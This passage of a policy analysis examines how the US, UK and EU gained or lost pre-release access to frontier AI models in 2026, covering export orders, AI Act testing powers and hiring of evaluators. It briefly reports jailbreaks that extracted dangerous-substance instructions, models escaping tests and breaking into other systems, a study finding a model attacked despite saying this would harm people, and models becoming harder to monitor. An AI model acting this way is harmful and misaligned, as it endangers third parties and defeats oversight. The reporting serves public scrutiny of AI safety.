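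Most other governments have not announced any early access. Setting up an AI safety institute did not entitle a government to Mythos, and a South Korean official told MLex that the way Anthropic was releasing the model had caused unease among the leading national institutes.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everybody. This account comes from the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which five senators write that the government cited a national security concern but did not disclose it. Anthropic suggested that the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according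 to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated in private for the next 18 days. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute. If that is right, the government used a ban on foreigners to improve its own access.

AISI had finished its pre-release tests by then. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not say whether it could still use them. One peer claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that extracted instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway.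 The minister confirmed the tests but did not address that claim.

No government seems to have gained an exemption through any of the three channels. The order applied equally to a British tester, a Japanese bank and a hostile intelligence service. But it named only the two newest models, so Japan may have kept the version it received ten days earlier.

The order was awkward to defend on security grounds because it also took the models away from people using them for protection. In a letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, a group of security leaders called it unilateral disarmament of Western cyber defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so attackers would soon have something similar. If the jailbreak was serious, a short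 suspension while Anthropic fixed it was still reasonable. But Anthropic would have had to fix it for American users too, so nationality was an odd basis for the restriction.

Officials kept influencing access after they lifted the order. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

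### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, left AISI out of pre-release testing. ITPro reports that British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

That explanation doesn't fit OpenAI. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in the same week or so. The institute had the same staff, budget and reputation in both cases, so its skills evidently weren't enough to get it access to Mythos 5.1. American policy towards Britain can't be the whole explanation either, unless that policy treated the two companies differently.

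Henry de Zoete, the adviser who had brought the developers' warnings to Downing Street in 2023, was now AISI's director. He addressed the gap when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete told him Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes his assurance that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". De Zoete chose his words carefully, because "a range" of models can leave out the most capable one from a leading developer.

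Parliament also had trouble getting access to AISI. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a response. AISI then offered a date during a recess. Byrne did not mention Mythos in the letter.

### The request from Washington

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed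 the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

The American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the companies were American, so "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The first reason makes some sense for a model that can discover unknown flaws, because American agencies would want to find the flaws in their own networks before anyone else could. It is less clear how much AISI added to the danger. It had been handling such models for years, though another copy in use abroad does give spies another target.

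The claim about policy is harder to accept, because AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, all since June. The official may have meant only that Americans should test models first, in which case Britain could still have tested them before the public got access. That would fit President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which puts the US government ahead of other partners. If so, only the length of Britain's wait changed in September.

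LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The dates neither confirm this nor rule it out, because Anthropic had withheld the model by 1 September, more than three weeks before anybody reported the request, and the press reports do not say when Cairncross's office made it. The best evidence of early American involvement is Anthropic's launch announcement, which says the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to other partners at home and abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

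So Washington probably influenced who got Mythos 5.1, but perhaps not through this request. Anthropic may have been keeping its June promise of early access, or it may have wanted to avoid a second shutdown. It had more reason to be careful than OpenAI because the administration had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and RUSI observes that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. The models also differed, since Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, while OpenAI was preparing Astra for the public.

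Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 three weeks before Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met Trump in New York on 22 September. Burnham was promoting AISI that week as a leader in global AI safety, while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Politico's story appeared two days after the meeting and looked like a rebuff, but their disagreement can't explain a decision Anthropic had already made.

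Unlike the June order, the September request apparently had no legal force. The companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and annoying the White House, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of Politico's report. After June, both companies knew that the Commerce Department could order what another official had only requested. A host state with that record may rarely need to use its legal powers.

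### How Britain got access back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adding that Trump's representatives and both companies had not immediately responded to questions.

The 17 days usually given for the interruption are the time between the two newspaper reports. The request must have come before the first report, and the reversal may have come before the second. The wait for Anthropic's most capable model had lasted at least 40 days by 11 October, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Access to OpenAI's models may have been interrupted only briefly or not at all, because the press found signs of compliance only at Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new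 AI models* lists the models at stake as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Once such models were on sale, AISI could presumably use them as a customer, but without the time and freedom it gets before a release. The interruption is therefore a less clean experiment than if all access had stopped and resumed on known dates.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October that the government had spent weeks working with American officials and developers to "retain" access. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying with the reversal, but nobody has said what Britain offered. Lobbying may have shortened the wait,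 but it is only one possible cause, and the American reviews may simply have finished.

The word "retain" was convenient for the government, because ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan's evidence that all was well was also weaker than it sounded. He announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request did not cover Google. Google had given Argon to selected cyber defenders and early testers on 30 September and opened it to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October, the day after the speech, according to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026). AISI was therefore testing the model before general release, but some defenders had already been using it for almost two weeks.

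Narayan expressed confidence that AISI would be able to test the latest models from the companies that the dispute was about, but he did not claim that it already had them. The Indian Express quotes his advice that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That advice seems to fit this arrangement, which had changed twice in about six weeks.

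AISI's published work since then suggests that its access to OpenAI's models has recovered. On 1 December the institute released its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. Help Net Security reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models on the range.

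There is less evidence for Anthropic. In October AISI researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model behind the institute's own July accident. They recreated the accident in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Few governments can do such careful work, but the model dated from June. By early December neither AISI nor Anthropic appeared to have announced that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

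### What the host state's veto costs

The United States can interrupt access for any foreign government, but each interruption also harms American interests. The five senators warned in August that unpredictable restrictions encourage allies and customers to turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. A share price is weak evidence of what governments will do, and the senators were arguing for a law of their own. Still, an ally that has lost a model overnight will probably hesitate to build a public service on its successor. That gives Washington a reason to keep interruptions short, and may be part of why it lifted the June order after 18 days.

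Britain can also try to develop technology that the United States needs. In the Lords debate, the minister described sovereignty as control over parts of the supply chain that others need, and cited a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. If a British chip became important to American developers, Britain could use it to bargain for access when Washington next restricted a model. That would take years, and it wouldn't help AISI test models in the meantime.

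Others want Britain to build its own model. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the House that the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. In a talk to parliamentarians reported by the University of Oxford (2026), the governance researcher Robert Trager asked whether Britain had "reliable, sovereign access" to the frontier. A British model could keep hospitals and ministries running if American ones became unavailable, but AISI would still need access to Mythos 5.1 to find out what that model can do.

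## Market size and legal power in the European Union

The European Union has no authority over the headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. If a large market gives a government leverage, the EU should be able to examine frontier models without hosting the leading developers. Since August 2026 it has also had the legal power to require such examinations. So far it has used its powers to ask questions, and there is no public sign that it has used them to test a model.

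### How a market becomes leverage

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether for money or free. A Californian company can avoid these duties by keeping its models off the EU market, but it would give up its European customers.

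The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for a stronger version of this idea. Companies often follow European rules everywhere, because making a separate product for Europe costs more than complying worldwide. The Act's safety duties seem well suited to spreading this way, since a developer that assesses a model's cyber risks before selling it in Europe has the results for its American customers too. Access for government testers is different, because a developer can give it only to officials in Brussels. Other governments then benefit only if the EU shares what it finds.

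The market's leverage also depends on the penalty. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, the Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal 15% of its European revenue, or about eight weeks of sales there. Exclusion from the market for a year would eliminate all of that revenue. Exclusion is the stronger threat, but it would also hurt the European businesses that use the model, so a developer may doubt that the EU would carry it out.

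### The powers in order of use

Developers' duties started a year before the European Commission's powers to enforce them. From 2 August 2025, developers had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and had to assess and reduce its systemic risks, such as loss of control or help with weapons. The AI Office could discuss compliance with them but couldn't force them to do anything until 2 August 2026. The Commission still prefers discussion and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

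| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Article 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance | Yes, since August |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test a model, itself or through outside experts, and demand access to it | None |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
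| Fine | Article 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

*Article 92* in the European Commission's edition of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to judge whether the developer complies, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without first making an information request. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

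Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests.

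In law, these powers give the Commission white-box access, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues distinguish. If it ever uses them in full, it could examine a model more deeply than any government is publicly known to have done.

Corrective measures range from an order to comply to a recall. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares these to commitments in competition cases, where companies promise changes to end an investigation without a finding against them. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

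*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the same maximum fine for breaking the safety rules, ignoring an information request and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for the last two, but the article contains no such tier. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% figure matters for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission must hear the developer's side before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

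### What the AI Office has asked

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, probably the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, publicized them on LinkedIn. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies received one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

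In October Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 had received questions on copyright (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to run an outside evaluation.

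The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which makes them look optional. According to Mondaq, companies may decline a simple request about an AI system (a product built on a model), but requests about general-purpose models are binding. All the companies replied, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Developers must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said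 they had done so. But she told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Information requests have the same weakness as the warnings Washington plans to collect, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. In November, a group of think tanks, researchers and members of the European Parliament argued in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and the Commission to use the rest of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

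The Commission may also have to defend its right to ask about these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The difficulty is probably that the Act binds companies that place models on the market, and a model in a laboratory may not have reached any market. In the Commission's favour, developers must give notice of an advanced model while they are still building it, so some duties clearly start earlier. If the narrow reading prevails, the EU will be weakest on unreleased models, the ones UK AISI most wants to test.

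Three months is too soon to call the AI Office slow. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to large online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. But frontier AI develops faster than social media. On 9 November, 11 weeks after its first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the answers, whereas Anthropic took about nine weeks to go from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

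### Who would run the tests

The AI Office needs testers to make much use of its right to test models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has a safety team of 38, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission said in September it was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

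It can bring in outsiders for the rest. The implementing regulation provides three ways to appoint them:

- The Commission can publish a call for experts and keep the successful applicants on a standing list, from which it can later choose without another competition.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can buy evaluations through the EU's ordinary procurement rules, which is how a tender to a testing company would work.

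The standing list is probably the best choice for an urgent test, because the Commission can vet people before it needs them. A tender takes longer, but the Commission can use it to pay a company to build something like AISI's cyber ranges, which one expert hired for a few weeks could hardly do.

The Commission will find it harder to secure independent experts than the procedure suggests. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. Christoph describes the supply of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staffing. Many of the people who know frontier models best have presumably learned about them by testing them for the companies. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still hire these people, but a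 developer that dislikes the result may use its right to object to the tester.

### Why access was slow in spring 2026

The simplest reason the AI Act did not bring the EU early access to Claude Mythos is that the Commission did not yet have enforcement powers under the Act. Anthropic announced the model in April, almost four months before the Commission could use those powers.

The limited release was a second obstacle, because a model that only selected partners can use may not be on the European market under the Act. This is a serious gap in market leverage, because a developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell widely has no European sales to lose, and governments have the most reason to examine such models.

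The Commission also wasn't ready to receive it. When OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier could not yet say whether the model would go to ENISA, the AI Office or the AI Office's parent department, and he gave no details of how the recipient would keep it secure, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, but Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. Anthropic had good reason to settle such questions before handing over a tool for breaking into computers.

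Expertise is harder to judge from outside. Virkkunen acknowledged in October that testing these models takes great skill and enough time. The Commission had no track record like AISI's to offer a developer in return for access.

The Commission's powers may still have helped indirectly. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, less than three weeks after the first information requests. But the talks had started months earlier, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI made its offer in May, when nobody could compel it, and later gave ENISA its newest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Companies that expected to answer to a regulator from August had a reason to cooperate earlier. But OpenAI might have wanted good relations with European governments anyway, and Anthropic moved more slowly despite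 facing the same deadline.

### What a law adds, and where it stops

A legal duty to provide access doesn't depend on a minister's personal relationships or a company's willingness to cooperate. If AISI loses access, it can complain or lobby, but the Commission could set a deadline and fine a developer that missed it. A later commissioner could enforce the same rule.

The EU has kept this part of the law intact under pressure. In April 2025 the Trump administration urged it to drop its code of practice for AI developers, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting. In July more than 45 companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act. Regnier answered that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause", according to The Decoder's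 *No grace period, no pause* (2025). In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not change the start date for its powers over general-purpose models.

Most of the leading developers have signed the code, which gives them a recognized way to show that they comply. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused and can expect more information requests, because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more. The signatures are some evidence that the European market matters to the companies, although signing a code is a much smaller concession than handing over weights.

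A developer that objects to the duties can release a model in the United States first and in Europe months later, or never. Without a European release, European officials would have a doubtful legal claim to test the model, but hackers elsewhere could still use it against European hospitals and banks. The developer could also lose European customers to rivals by delaying. That risk is smaller if all the leading companies delay, or if each expects its model to be far ahead of the others.

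American retaliation is the other danger. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its digital markets rules, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission was willing to provoke him over Google, so his threats do not always stop it. They may still make it reluctant to ban an American model, which would be a bigger step than another fine.

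The US government can also stop a developer from complying with EU demands. If the Commission had been able to demand Anthropic's newest models under Article 92 during the American ban in June, the company would have had to choose between a European fine and breaking an American order. Threatening to close the European market would have had little effect, because the American order had already cut off European customers' access to the models. Market size gives the EU leverage over a developer that is free to sell there, but much less over the developer's host state.

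### Should Britain legislate?

Britain chose voluntary agreements, and until September 2026 they gave it earlier access than European law gave the EU. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, which had no enforcement powers until August 2026.

The debate about a law for AISI involves two proposals that are easy to confuse. One is the founding law that Labour promised, which would protect the institute but would not oblige any company to share a model. The other would oblige companies to share models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri note would also take legislation. The case for compulsion is that goodwill has become less certain, and that a duty would apply to developers whether or not they cooperate.

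Britain has good reasons to be cautious about compelling developers. Its economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer would lose much less by leaving the British market. A British law could not overrule an American order, and in 2026 American officials probably did more than developers to interrupt AISI's work. Compulsion could also damage existing cooperation, because developers might be less open about their safeguards with a body that could use the details as evidence.

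Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They propose that it help British companies that check AI systems, set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research subjects such as how to trace what an AI agent has done. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. This work would be useful and would not need the US government's permission, but ministers would not learn from it what forthcoming models can do.

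One compromise would be to give a separate regulator the power to demand access and let AISI run the tests. The EU has arrived at a similar arrangement by accident, with ENISA testing Mythos while the AI Office enforces the Act. Developers would want to know whether the testers' findings go to the regulator. If so, the separation protects the companies less than it seems to. Otherwise, the regulator again has to rely on what developers tell it.

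## Hiring rules and pay

A government needs people who can test a model, whether it gets access through a law or through goodwill, and frontier developers want to hire the same people. Britain bypassed its usual civil-service rules on pay and recruitment, which fits the view that these rules matter most. But that view doesn't easily explain why the American centre has far fewer staff despite having many of the same freedoms.

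### What the jobs pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. Its *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers who work on controlling AI agents, divides each salary into a base and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The allowance nearly doubles the base, which is presumably close to what an ordinary official of that grade earns. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at the top level.

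Maximum pay has not changed for some time. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an older AISI advertisement, lists the same maximum of £145,000, with a base of £68,770. The base has since risen by £5,835, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

The Star reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". AISI's pay ceiling of £145,000 is about $195,000, so an offer of $2 million is about ten times as much. The comparison is crude, because a developer's package usually includes shares that may lose value, and only the most sought-after researchers get such offers. But even if AISI doubled its ceiling, it would pay those researchers only about a fifth of what they could earn elsewhere.

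AISI's pay compares much better with that of other public employers. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a security researcher job in 2026 at well below AISI's lowest technical salary. A senior AISI engineer can earn 83% of the pay offered for the job of running the science department's AI policy (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The American figure comes from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The table converts pounds at $1.34.

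| Job | Advertised pay | In US dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing Institute, security researcher | £45,505–£51,465 | $61,000–$69,000 |
| UK AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$194,000 |
| NIST, frontier assessment | $121,785–$197,200 | $122,000–$197,000 |
| UK science department, director general for AI | Up to £174,000 | Up to $233,000 |

AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. A higher maximum salary can't be the reason, because the British and American ceilings are almost the same.

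AISI also advertises access to models before release, plenty of computing power, and freedom to do research without having to ship a product, all of which might attract people. It promises early responsibility too, and the head of its red team is 25. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. However, their evidence is an article by the regulator that approved AISI's hiring methods, so it is not a neutral source on how well those methods worked.

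### Hiring without open competition

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. That normally means advertising the job and assessing every applicant against the same published criteria. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten, including those for temporary appointments, highly specialist skills and secondments, in which another employer lends a member of its staff.

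Departments can make most temporary appointments of up to two years without the Commission's approval. They need approval in advance if the appointment is longer, or if the salary reaches the minimum for a director, a senior grade known as Pay Band 2. The salary rule is awkward for a technical institute, because a good software engineer can earn as much as a director without managing anybody.

In 2024 AISI took its hiring problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission. The researchers it wanted were used to employers taking about a week from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI could not have hired that quickly if it had to ask permission for each researcher. The Commission therefore gave it a "class approval", agreeing in advance to a small number of appointments of a certain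 type, on condition that every candidate went through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then choose its own people and report back to the Commission, which raised the number as the reports came in.

The resulting appointments are public when the pay is high enough. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people whom departments reported between April and October 2025, including 15 at AISI. All 15 got temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18, mostly lawyers and academics, were on secondment. The AISI jobs include a head of alignment and a chief information security officer, but also two software engineers. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and anyone whose name is confidential, so AISI probably hired more than 15 people this way.

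Neither AISI nor the Commission seems to have published AISI's average hiring time. The one-week figure is what candidates expect from industry. AI Security Institute's *Careers* describes one or two skills tests and two to four interviews for a technical job, including a conversation with the leadership. A candidate could finish these in a week, but only if everyone involved made time at short notice.

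Some ordinary hiring and promotion rules still get in the way. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, complains in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* about rigid promotion structures, name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels. Hiding names is meant to prevent bias, but the best evidence of a researcher's ability is often published work, which is hard to judge without knowing who wrote it.

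### Old rules and new permissions

Governments make exceptions to hiring and pay rules only when somebody asks, so the exceptions may only reflect political attention. We can check this by separating the rules Britain already had from those it relaxed for AISI.

The power to make exceptions dates from a 2010 law, and departments use it routinely. In 2024-25 they made 4,498 of their 60,544 appointments by exception, about 7% (Civil Service Commission annual report, 2025). An early advertisement from the AI Safety Institute used existing exceptions, offering a "Temporary (not fair and open)" contract of 12 to 24 months and inviting loans and secondments. The taskforce had built its first team in four months in 2023, before the institute approached the Commission about its difficulties, so class approvals can't explain how Britain started testing models. They may explain part of how the team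 grew, but public staff figures aren't detailed enough to show whether staff numbers jumped after 2024.

AISI did get special treatment later. Its class approvals were a pilot, and its technical salaries are outside the pay framework that covers most of the government's digital specialists. Ministers could not order the approvals, because the Commission is independent, but they could give AISI a good case for them. The Commission accepted that the team had to meet an "urgent strategic goal" and that its skills could not be found elsewhere in government. A department whose ministers had no interest in AI testing would have struggled to claim the same urgency.

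Still, the Commission turns down very few requests. In 2024-25 it considered 461, approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and refused eight. Departments presumably don't submit requests they expect to fail, so these figures overstate how lenient the Commission is. Even so, permission seems to have been fairly easy to get for a department with a plausible reason. AISI was unusual in wanting to hire dozens of AI researchers and having the money to pay them.

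AISI also kept this freedom after the prime minister who first wanted the institute left office. All 15 appointments on the 2025 list came under Keir Starmer, when Downing Street was more interested in AI's benefits. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until 2026, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government has in many ways declined, because a team that uses its freedom to get results tends to be given more. Irving is sympathetic to AISI, but the Commission's decision to raise its allowance fits his account.

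The Commission has since offered the same approach to other organisations, which may allow a cleaner test of how much flexible rules matter. If some of them hire scarce specialists quickly without a prime minister's backing, flexible rules deserve more of the credit for AISI than the British record so far supports.

### The American centre's unused freedom

Formal rules allow the American centre to hire about as flexibly as AISI. NIST, its parent agency, advertised a job testing biological AI models under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when there is a "severe shortage of candidates". NIST also has its own pay system, linked to performance. One NIST vacancy offers an appointment that managers can extend for up to four years without another competition. That is twice as long as the standard AISI contract.

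The process is still slow by industry standards. NIST accepted applications for the frontier assessment job from 3 to 23 February 2026. Those 20 days are almost three times as long as the whole hiring process is supposed to take at a developer. The Trump administration's target for federal hiring in general is under 80 days.

Political decisions did more damage than procedure. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and wrote that the AI safety institute was "effectively done for". NIST actually dismissed 73 people in early March, all of them on probation, a period in which new federal employees have little protection. Axios (2025) reports that 42 of them worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chip factories under the CHIPS Act, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Route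 Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) describes the same 42 as people hired under the Act's special provisions for experts in critical technologies.

If Route Fifty is right, people hired through a fast route were among the easiest to remove because they had arrived recently. The testing centre seems to have lost few people, if any. But it was barely a year old and must have consisted largely of recent recruits, so a researcher comparing job offers that spring would have had good reason to choose a company instead.

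A hiring freeze made recruitment harder. According to OPM, the government's personnel office, it applied to all executive agencies and every type of civilian appointment, with exemptions for areas such as national security. In October 2025 the president extended it with no end date. Each agency also had to set up a committee of political appointees to approve every vacancy, according to FedManager's *Federal Hiring Changes*. The centre was still able to recruit, possibly by using the national security exemption, since its advertisement for the biology job calls the work "national security-related". By March 2026 it was openly looking for more experts (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

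Money would have limited the centre in any case. At $300,000 for each specialist, its whole appropriation would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Direct-hire authority doesn't help an agency that can't afford the specialist or needs a political appointee's signature to fill the job. The American case is therefore evidence that flexible hiring alone doesn't explain which governments can examine frontier AI. It is weaker evidence on whether some flexibility is necessary, because both countries with a record of testing unreleased models had it.

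### Other ways round the civil service

The European Commission can hire AI specialists on fixed-term contracts without putting them through the long competition for permanent officials. But it pays them by grade and step on a common scale, and they normally have to be citizens of a member state. Britain's AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. An American engineer who has just left OpenAI can therefore join the British government much more easily than they could join the EU AI Office.

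Japan relies heavily on borrowed staff. Ministries and companies second people to its institute, which is part of a public agency for information technology. This is quick because the staff are already recruited and trained, and their home employers may keep paying them. But secondees eventually go back, taking what they have learned about testing with them. Those from companies may also end up testing a model that their employer sells or depends on.

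Singapore and South Korea put their institutes outside the ordinary civil service. Singapore's is a centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's is in a state-funded electronics research institute. Researchers there can keep a scientific career and publish, and the institute can use academic hiring procedures. But being outside the civil service doesn't guarantee higher pay. The Turing Institute, a charity free of civil-service pay scales, offers its security researcher about a third of AISI's top salary.

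None of these three countries is publicly known to have tested an unreleased frontier model with its own team. Their arrangements may have solved the hiring problem without securing access to models, or the countries may never have had enough money to find out how well the arrangements work. Singapore's civil service has an excellent reputation, so it could have been a test of the theory that a strong professional civil service is what counts, but Singapore gave the job to a university.

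### Conflicts of interest and contracts that run out

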